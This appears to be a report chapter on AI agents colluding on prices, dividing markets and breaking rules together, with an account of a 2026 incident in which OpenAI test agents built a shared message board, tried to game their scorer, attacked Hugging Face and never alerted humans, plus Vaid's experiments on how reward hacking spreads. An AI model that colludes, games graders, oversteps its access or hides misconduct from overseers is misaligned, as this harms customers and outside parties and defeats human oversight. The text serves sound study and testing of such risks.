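Mixing models somewhat reduces shared blind spots, so it might also disrupt collusion. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, using a market with four sellers. The agents ran on the cheapest current models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods.

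The table shows how much the sellers captured of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
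| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Across all the combinations, mixed markets captured 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices usually fell for about 30 periods and then levelled off, so markets with a high opening price tended to settle higher. GPT agents kept changing their prices, and most markets that included them never settled.

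When two Gemini agents competed with two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents kept prices up but earned less from them. The Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average. The DeepSeek agents charged six cents less, at 1.79, and made noticeably higher profits as a result. A company could therefore help keep market prices high while its own results look ordinary.

Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly, and most of the differences between particular mixes of models and the corresponding single-model markets are too uncertain to rely on. Diversity is also hard to use as a remedy in practice, because a company can choose its own model but not its competitors' models, and agreeing with them on who will use which would itself be coordination.

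### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up products or regions. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied a market in which two firms decide how much of two goods to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end, and could see the previous 15 rounds. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, each against a copy of itself.

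Many of the models divided the market. In one GPT-4.1 run, each firm became the only producer of the good it could make more cheaply, and customers' gains were about 27% lower than under normal competition. Some specialisation would be reasonable with these costs, but under normal competition the cheaper producer would make only about 64% of each good. The firms also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, when they had almost no reason to specialise.

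Once an agent had left a market, it never went back, even though returning would have paid in the short run. The condition for high prices helps to explain why. If each firm acts as a monopolist in its own good, it earns 1,800 a round (C). Entering the other market would raise this to 2,000 for one round (D), while normal competition in both markets would bring in 1,444 a round (N). The threshold is therefore (D − C) / (D − N) = 200 / 556, or about 0.36, so even an agent that puts much less weight on future profits than on current ones can do better by staying out.

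Managers could easily miss this kind of collusion because it may not involve a sudden price rise. An agent that stops offering a product in one region, citing low margins, might be making a sensible decision. The decision would be more suspicious if a competitor's agent withdrew from a different region at about the same time.

### Coordination or poor play

A high price does not prove collusion, because an agent that doesn't understand its market may charge too much. Researchers had already raised this objection to the Q-learning experiments, where some high prices seemed to occur because the programs had not tried enough alternatives.

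Some language-model results clearly fit this explanation. In Lee's GPT-only markets, 14 of 20 runs drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, well above the monopoly price. The sellers were losing profit, and their notes contained no profit calculations, just a rule to stay near the other prices. Four of the 20 Gemini-only markets froze at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what normal competition would have given it. The Gemini agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Someone reading their notes would have found apparent evidence of successful collusion in a market where everyone was doing badly. (Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, also found that reading agents' reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.)

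Other results are hard to explain as incompetence. Keppo and colleagues found that their model came within 1% of the best price when it had no competitors, and that two impatient agents reached the competitive price. Making both agents patient raised the price by 22%. A model that was just bad at pricing would be unlikely to get the first two cases right. The model may still have recognised a textbook problem and given the textbook answer, which would be less likely in a messy real market.

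*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) makes a similar argument using a market where firms choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. Language models, especially GPT-4, made near-optimal decisions against opponents that followed fixed competitive strategies or always chose the best response to recent results. When the models played each other, they produced less and prices rose, sometimes to twice the competitive level. The abstract gives a different figure of up to 200% above the competitive level, which would be three times that level. The models' investment decisions remained close to optimal, so they seem to have misjudged only how much to produce, the decision that affects everyone's price.

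This is good evidence that the models can optimise against a predictable opponent, but weaker evidence that they were colluding, because an opponent that is also learning is harder to optimise against. Small firms in the larger simulated markets produced about as much as they would under competition, or more, so the models were not following a general rule to restrict output.

In the repeated game, the threat of a price war discourages undercutting. The GPT-4 agents that Fish and colleagues studied behaved roughly this way. But after the first 30 periods in Lee's markets, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. With so little punishment, a rival could take customers at low risk. Prices probably stayed high anyway because the agents had stopped experimenting.

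I think both explanations are correct in different cases, and profit is the best way to tell them apart. A company whose agent drifts above the monopoly price loses money and has a reason to fix the agent. If the agent is part of a profitable high-price pattern, the company has no such reason, so that pattern is more likely to last. Customers are worse off either way. In the GPT-only markets, they did slightly worse than they would have under a cartel.

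### How far the simulations apply to real markets

The simulated markets usually have two to five sellers with equal costs, one product each and constant demand. No new competitor enters unless the researcher adds one, no large customers negotiate, and no sales manager overrides a price that looks wrong. These simplifications make it easier for agents to detect one another's moves and find a stable high price.

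Ordinary pricing programs often compete well under the same conditions. Bichler and colleagues ran every pairing of seven standard learning methods in the market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. Of the 21 pairings without the method called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Some took millions of periods to get there, but a language-model agent can settle on a high price within a few dozen.

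Results also change with details that should not matter. According to Stanford Law School's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, one set of simulations gave different outcomes in English and Portuguese. Collusion is therefore not inevitable, but a company also cannot rely on tests of a slightly different version to assume its own agent is safe.

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In a 2024 study that Lee summarises, Assad and co-authors found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations to predict demand, a single adopter should have benefited too. Tacit collusion therefore explains the pattern better than improved forecasting does, although margins alone cannot show how the programs reached the higher prices.

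Those programs were not language models, so the study supports the general concern about pricing software but doesn't show that current agents behave the same way. There is no comparable evidence on language models yet, because companies have only recently started using them to set prices. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as early users of generative AI pricing tools.

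### Which company settings raise the risk

The experiments suggest that a pricing agent needs the closest attention when it has few competitors, sells a product similar to theirs, and can see their price changes quickly. Markets for fuel, flights, hotel rooms and popular products on online marketplaces often meet these conditions. Instructing the agent to maximise long-run profit adds to the risk, as does giving it a full history of rivals' prices.

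An agent can settle on high prices with a competitor that doesn't use a language model. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price one step whenever it made a sale and lowered it one step whenever it didn't. The agent began matching the program's price in period 3. Every tie counted as a sale for the program, so both prices kept rising until they reached the maximum in period 21. A company could probably get a similar result if its language-model agent competed with a rival's old price-matching script.

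This behaviour can also harm companies as buyers. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour among agents bidding in auctions. A company that invites tenders from a small group of suppliers may receive bids from agents that have learned not to compete hard. If it publishes every bid after each round, it gives those agents the information they need to respond to one another.

A vendor that sets prices for several competitors can raise prices even if no agents collude. If its software chooses prices to maximise the clients' combined profit, the vendor is acting as a monopolist. The clients don't set their own prices, so none is tempted to undercut the others and the condition on δ no longer matters. In the simulated two-seller market, this would raise the price from $1.47 to $1.92, an increase of about 31%.

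The risk is smaller, but remains, if the vendor prices for each client separately and uses data from all of them. Each client's agent then responds to information that competitors would normally keep private, and it can detect a price cut almost at once. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted this kind of information sharing. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal data access supports the theory behind that case. If a vendor gives each client a separate copy of the software and keeps their data separate, the main concern is correlated behaviour, since the copies may react to a change in costs in the same way.

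A company buying a pricing service should therefore ask whether the vendor also works for its competitors, whether the competitors' non-public data affects the company's prices, and whose profit the software maximises. It should get the answers in writing, because it probably cannot check them from its own prices.

### What reduces high prices

The easiest change is to rewrite the prompt, but results are mixed. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the prompt lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A written ban had almost no benefit in a more demanding test.

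*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that test, which used the two-good market from Lin and colleagues. It compared agents with no rules, agents whose prompts prohibited collusion and market division, and agents subject to enforced penalties. Each condition had 90 runs, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against each other.

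A program, not a language model, handled enforcement. It checked each round for signs of market division, such as one firm making most of a good. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension from the market. Every round, agents received a notice explaining their status and how to recover from a penalty.

| Condition | Runs with severe market division |
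|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The ban made GPT-5 Mini slightly worse on average, while enforcement reduced market division in all six model combinations. The rules alone were rarely enough to make the agents comply. At least one warning or penalty was needed in 81 of the 90 runs, and the program imposed 427 fines in total.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the size of the penalty with a condition much like the earlier one. If enforcement catches the agents with probability p and the expected penalty is S, then pS must be at least the extra profit from colluding, C − N. The two kettle shops gain 50 a week from high prices, so if enforcement catches them one time in four, the penalty must be at least 200.

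The main weakness of the experiment is that the enforcement program and the final score used nearly the same measures. Agents could have learned to keep their market shares below the program's thresholds without competing much harder, and the researchers warn that agents might game fixed thresholds. Total profit fell by 16%, but that includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

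Penalties that grow with the overcharge may be harder to game. Garra subtracted the expected damages for high prices from the agents' profits. With the profitability prompt, this brought prices close to the competitive level, and the difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant. Adding an active new seller had a stronger effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. Sellers may not be able to sustain prices that low, so the result shows that a new competitor can break up a pattern of high prices, but it doesn't show where prices would settle.

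Deshpande and Jacobson found that controlling only the largest firms was enough to return the whole market to competitive prices. Those firms had to choose the output that was best for them given what the others had recently produced. A regulator would need to know demand and costs well enough to check whether they complied, which is realistic in few markets.

Most of these measures need a marketplace operator or a regulator, because no single seller can fine its competitors or create new ones. A seller can still limit how much of its rivals' price history its own agent sees, mention in the prompt that lower prices may win customers, and require a person to approve prices above a set margin over cost. The approval requirement is probably the most dependable, since it works whether the agent is colluding or just pricing badly. Any change to the model, the prompt or the format of the price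 history should count as a new pricing system, because each alone has changed the outcome in at least one experiment.

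## How agents inside one organisation come to break rules together

Agents inside one organisation often share files, messages and records of finished work, so they can influence each other more directly than pricing agents at rival companies, which can usually only watch one another's prices. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents used a channel of this kind to organise an attack on another company, although nobody had told them to. Rule-breaking can also spread without coordination. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat.

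### What happened at OpenAI

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was unintended collusion, since the agents broke the rules of their tests and harmed an outside company without any person telling them to coordinate.

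Wijk and colleagues give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

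The shared channel began with an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are unintentionally impossible to break into through the specified weakness. After hours of work, one agent decided that its target was among them. It had noticed other agents using the same internal system for downloading software, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Another agent reasoned, on finding the channel, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

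OpenAI's own analysis also suggests that agents turned to each other mainly when they were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the hardest 22% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Deleting the messages would not have solved the problem for long. OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards during training since May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the download system after a security problem, and the replacement wiped one of these boards. OpenAI had not detected the board at the time, according to Anderson's analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Two days later, a new set of agents had built another.

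Training probably contributed to agents breaking rules together. OpenAI trains its agents to communicate because one agent often has to direct several helpers. Forlini quotes OpenAI as saying that unintended communication "rose sharply over the course of training". According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as helpers also made them more willing to defer to other agents. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this.

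### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board appeared, a second agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had founded the board. OpenAI allowed the second agent to do much more work before stopping, a limit known as its budget. The founder, whose own budget was running low, sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

The successor decided to delegate instead of trying to "own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Nobody had appointed this agent, and the group did not depend on it. When attention moved to Hugging Face, other agents took over most of the coordination.

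The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a piece of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate with a backup announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner thanked the teammate when it returned. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, took their silence as consent and went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them.

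Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. The successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might end their work for good. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the recruit apparently agreed.

The pricing models, which assume that each agent looks after its own profit, would have predicted little of this. Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that took help without giving any and noticed none. However, the sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing a forbidden answer, and others were about to run out of budget anyway. One concluded "Sacrifice rational" after estimating that it had almost nothing left to lose.

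It is also unclear how much the organisation achieved. The agents reached some milestones that a single agent probably could not have, but they duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and sometimes crashed themselves. By 13 July they had not found a general way to trick the scorer.

### What the agents seemed to want

Most of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted their answers straight away. As with AI Village's invented contact list, a false belief had spread through a shared channel, but this time it gave hundreds of agents a reason to break into another company's systems.

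The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
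| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents that took part in the attack were following another agent's assignment, so obedience to a leader does not explain most of the participation. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how it would help them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

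Many of the agents recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assigned task. One identified it as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen access. A third noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The group enforced some limits of its own. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But the agent that vetoed the email had found the stolen login details that made the attack possible, and it did not object to the attack itself.

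### Why no agent told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. They found between three and six, none of which did so. One thought it wasn't its job to report exposed login details. Others saw no obvious way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Some raised concerns on the message board, which they had come to treat as a legitimate authority.

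The agents' ethical concerns did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

An organisation could give its agents a simple way to report problems, which these agents seem to have lacked. That would remove one reason for silence, but agents would probably still see reporting as someone else's job, so their instructions would need to make it part of theirs.

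### How far to trust the investigation

Critics have objected to the limits OpenAI set on the investigation. The investigation covered only events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from the last week. The investigators could not ask how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They also could not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, in which agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

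The investigators list these gaps themselves. They also say that OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked for more data. Their first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, but the final set covered just over 90% of the activity on the main message board. Their account of that one week is therefore fairly complete, but it doesn't cover what happened before or afterwards.

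OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. Critics doubt that investigators can be independent of a company when they depend on its goodwill for future access. Wijk and colleagues answer that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the removals they disclose. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims.

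Using an OpenAI model to read the transcripts is harder to defend. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. For example, one agent described a malicious change it was trying to get Hugging Face to accept in innocent-sounding terms, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another copy of Sol suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

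Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a failed test of the idea that people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI. Greenblatt agrees that good methods for overseeing large groups of agents don't yet exist, and half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". But he argues that nobody could have understood so much material without AI. The team checked the most important claims by hand and had no strong reason to expect the model to sabotage the work, though Wijk and colleagues concede they might not have noticed if it had. Using a model from another company would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but models from different companies also share blind spots.

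These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from stored records, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. The findings about the agents' motives depend much more on Sol's judgement. If Sol were sympathetic to the agents, it would probably understate their deception, but it would have little reason to overlook agents that tried to do the right thing. The finding that almost no agents considered telling a human is therefore probably one of the more reliable ones.

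### Whether the group caused the behaviour

Even a perfect investigation could not have shown how much the agents led one another to misbehave. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 agents that joined the board were also a small minority, only 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000. The board may have turned well-behaved agents into attackers, or it may mostly have gathered agents that were already misbehaving and helped them do more damage.

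Vaid's experiments can separate these explanations because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat. The experiments concerned reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent would therefore submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while a cheating agent would write code that produced the wrong answer.

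Vaid ran 17 experiments, fixing the design and analysis of each in advance. Vaid reports 20,111 agents from six models but counts an agent again in each round, so there were closer to 12,000 separate agents. The first 14 experiments, which account for about four-fifths of the 20,111, all used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing each member's previous submission and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. This was mainly due to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the two groups also differed in whether they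 had a team.)

Once the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may arise because problems that are easy to cheat on produce both more cheats for others to see and more agents able to copy them. To control for this, Vaid planted cheats in the file and gave each group the same problems. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Seeing an accepted cheat therefore does cause much more cheating, though for Luna the effect is smaller than a comparison with the 7% who cheated alone would suggest.

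Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, which also shows that an honest option was available. Anthropic's models may not always do this well, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and co-authors in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What rejecting a cheat changes

A cheat can keep spreading among agents after a reviewer catches it. Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it most often when it was labelled as accepted, but most agents also copied it when it was labelled as rejected. Copying of the accepted cheat fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line below it reporting that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the agent responsible.

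Vaid also tried an AI reviewer that read the code itself. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat.

Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. They may also learn from the cheat how to pass a test they could not pass honestly. The label experiments suggest that both matter, because permission explains why accepted cheats spread most, but only the second explanation easily accounts for why agents also copied rejected ones.

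Other results fit the idea that agents learn from whatever seems to work. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test and none cheat, 14% cheated, while none of the agents shown an empty file did. A company can therefore encourage cheating just by letting agents see that following the rules leads to failure.

A warning from an honest agent helped, but its effect depended on its timing and position. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

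| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning in the team chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note in the file that the test was faulty | 81% |
| An accepted cheat, and an honest agent's note in the file giving up on the task | 93% |

A warning worked well before the system had accepted the cheat but poorly afterwards, and repeating it also helped. In another experiment, with unlabelled cheats, one warning cut the number of cheating agents from 61 to 12 of the 80, and a second cut it to 2.

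### How far cheating spreads

Vaid tested whether cheating could spread from one agent through a large organisation, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but none of that work was labelled as accepted. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and another 64 always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. When the 64 honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

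Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. This comparison was not randomised, except for the neighbours of the planted cheater, so the difference may partly reflect which problems were easier to cheat on. Team size alone did not cause the cheating, since there were only 2 cases among 159 agents in teams of 256 that had an empty file.

The evidence on whether cheating becomes a habit is mixed. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% against 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting a new conversation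 for each task may therefore prevent much of the carry-over, provided the new agent cannot see the old cheat.

### What the incident and the experiments have in common

| Condition | OpenAI incident | Vaid's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | An estimated 30–40% of target programs | Every task with a faulty test, for an agent that followed the rules |
| Shared channel | Agents improvised it | The researcher provided it |
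| Visible example | Agents posted their methods and results | The file showed a teammate's cheat |
| Common goal | Tricking the scorer | None, since each agent only had to pass its own test |
| Approval | Only from other agents | From an automatic check in some conditions |
| Organisation | Assignments, owners and vetoes | None, apart from a few chat messages |

The first three conditions were present in both cases, and Vaid's results suggest that they are enough for rule-breaking to spread without a common goal. But a common goal may explain why OpenAI's agents did more than copy one another. Unlike Vaid's agents, which had nothing to gain from a teammate's success, they would all have benefited from a general way to trick the scorer, so it made sense to divide the work and share the results.

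Agents can also come to break rules together without a system's approval. The scorer had not accepted any of the methods OpenAI's agents were trying to develop, and the agents expected it to reject a plain cheat. They seem to have taken other agents' participation as permission instead. This fits the networks, where cheating spread without any accepted labels.

### Whether ordinary business agents would do the same

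The whole OpenAI incident seems unlikely to recur in most offices. The tasks involved hacking, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses in software. Many had budgets that let them run for days, and hundreds faced the same kind of obstacle at once. Most of the agents used an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its products. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the incident, but a company that runs an open model on its own computers may have no equivalent safeguards.

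The unreleased model cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined in too. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. But those were also cybersecurity tests, so the evidence of agents building their own communication channels still comes mainly from settings that reward hacking.

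Simple copying is a more realistic concern for an ordinary business because it doesn't require hacking skills, long runs or an unreleased model. Suppose an insurer has twenty agents closing old claims, and its system won't close a claim without an inspection report. Some claims were never inspected, so the agents can't close them honestly. Their instructions prohibit placeholder documents, but one agent attaches a blank page and the system marks the claim as closed. The other agents can read the claim history, where they find a way around the rule and a "closed" status that makes it look acceptable.

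No experiment has tested a case like this. Vaid used only programming problems with one faulty test, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and notes that nobody knows how often a first cheat occurs among agents at work. Business tasks may also be less clear-cut, so an agent may not recognise that a blank page works as easily as it recognises that code passes a test. Its training may also make it more careful with customers' claims than with a programming exercise.

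The insurer can still remove the conditions that made cheating spread, probably most usefully by letting agents close a claim as "no inspection took place" and counting this as finished work. Vaid's agents could report a faulty test, but the system still marked their work as rejected, so an honest report looked like a failure to everyone who read the file. The insurer should also have the system check a document's contents before closing the claim, in line with Vaid's advice to accept work only after it passes tests that agents can't see. When a reviewer rejects a claim because of a blank page, removing it from the history other agents can read may also help. Vaid proposes this as a subject for future research, and nobody has yet measured its benefit, but it is a reasonable precaution. The insurer would need to keep the original in a separate record for investigators.

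## Testing and monitoring agents as a group

The insurer in the last example could make all of those changes and still not know whether they had worked. It has to test its claims agents together, because an agent tested alone cannot copy another agent's blank page. It then has to keep monitoring them, because no test covers everything they will encounter in use.

### Why separate tests prove little

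Most of Vaid's agents would have passed an individual test, since few cheated until they saw a teammate do it. An agent's behaviour may also change after several rounds of messages, and Reid and colleagues note in their 2025 report that a tester cannot write out every possible message history by hand. If an agent receives 20 messages, and each could be an approval, a rejection or a question, there are 3²⁰ possible sequences, or about 3.5 billion.

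An organisation also can't work out a group's failure rate from the individual rates. Suppose a purchasing agent and a reviewing agent each make a mistake in 1% of individual tests. Those tests don't show how often the two would split orders between them, because each agent was tested alone. The pair could even make fewer mistakes than either agent alone, if the reviewer catches most of the purchaser's mistakes. Individual tests are still worth doing first because they are cheap and find basic faults.

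### A sequence of group tests

Group tests need a closed copy of the real system. It should contain the agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, their shared files and message channels, the existing permissions and checks, and simulated customers or suppliers. No payment or message should be able to leave it. Someone has to confirm this, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

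A company with purchasing and reviewing agents could then work through four steps:

1. Run a few agents. One purchasing agent and one reviewing agent handle an ordinary week of orders. The company compares the results with those of its staff, or of a single agent doing the whole job, so that it knows what normal looks like.
2. Add agents and rounds. The company moves to ten purchasing agents and then fifty, over several simulated months. Some behaviour appears only once agents have had time to adapt to each other. Changing the number of agents and the number of rounds separately shows which one matters.
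3. Introduce faults. The company cuts off a message channel, makes a tool fail, gives two agents contradictory instructions, or adds an agent that malfunctions. It should also include some orders that nobody can complete within the rules, because impossible tasks preceded the rule-breaking in both of the cases in the previous section.
4. Plant an example of rule-breaking. The company adds a split order to the history that agents can read, marked as approved, and counts how many agents copy it. It also needs runs with an honest history, because some agents may split orders anyway.

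The planted example is based on Vaid's method, and the other steps mostly follow Reid and colleagues. They advise treating an agent with a reworded prompt or a new tool as a different agent and repeating the tests. They also suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes.

After the closed tests, the company runs a pilot with real orders, on a limited scale and under extra supervision. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise the agents less closely. The company should therefore reduce supervision gradually and keep comparing the results, because a successful pilot does not prove that the agents can work alone.

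### How many runs a test needs

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so one clean run means little. If a failure occurs in a proportion p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, testers need about 3/p runs, where p is the probability that the failure occurs in a given run. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs therefore requires about 300 runs, and one that occurs in 0.1% requires about 3,000.

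If 300 runs produce no failures, the company can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but that may not be low enough. At a rate of 0.5%, a company that processes 10,000 orders a month would average 50 failures a month, and 300 test runs would show no failures 22% of the time. One failure in 300 runs also leaves the rate uncertain, since it is compatible with anything from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

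The runs also have to be independent. Fifteen runs with 20 agents each do not count as 300 independent runs, because one agent's cheating can spread to the other agents in the same run.

Testers can find rare failures in fewer runs by deliberately introducing faults. If a broken tool raises the failure rate to 20%, 14 runs give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. To estimate how often the failure would happen in normal use, the company then has to allow for how often the fault occurs. If the tool breaks in one run out of 200, this failure would affect only 0.1% of runs.

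Comparing two conditions takes more runs than spotting a single failure. If 5% of runs with an honest history contain a split order, and a planted example raises that to 20%, the company needs about 75 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to the simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying it by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of three, a simulated rate of 2% becomes 6%. They don't give a way to calculate the factor, so choosing it takes judgement. If the simulation shows no failures, the multiplied rate is still zero, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the rate, which is 1% after 300 clean runs.

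### The collusion test in EconEvals

Before building its own tests, a company can check whether the model it plans to use tends to collude. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, published a set of tests of how language models make economic decisions. One of them, Collusiveness versus Competitiveness, turns the pricing game from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* into a standard test. It produces three scores:

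- The litmus score measures where the model's choices fall between colluding and competing.
- The reliability score measures how consistent those choices are.
- The competency score measures how well the model does the same task, or a very similar one, when it has a single clear objective.

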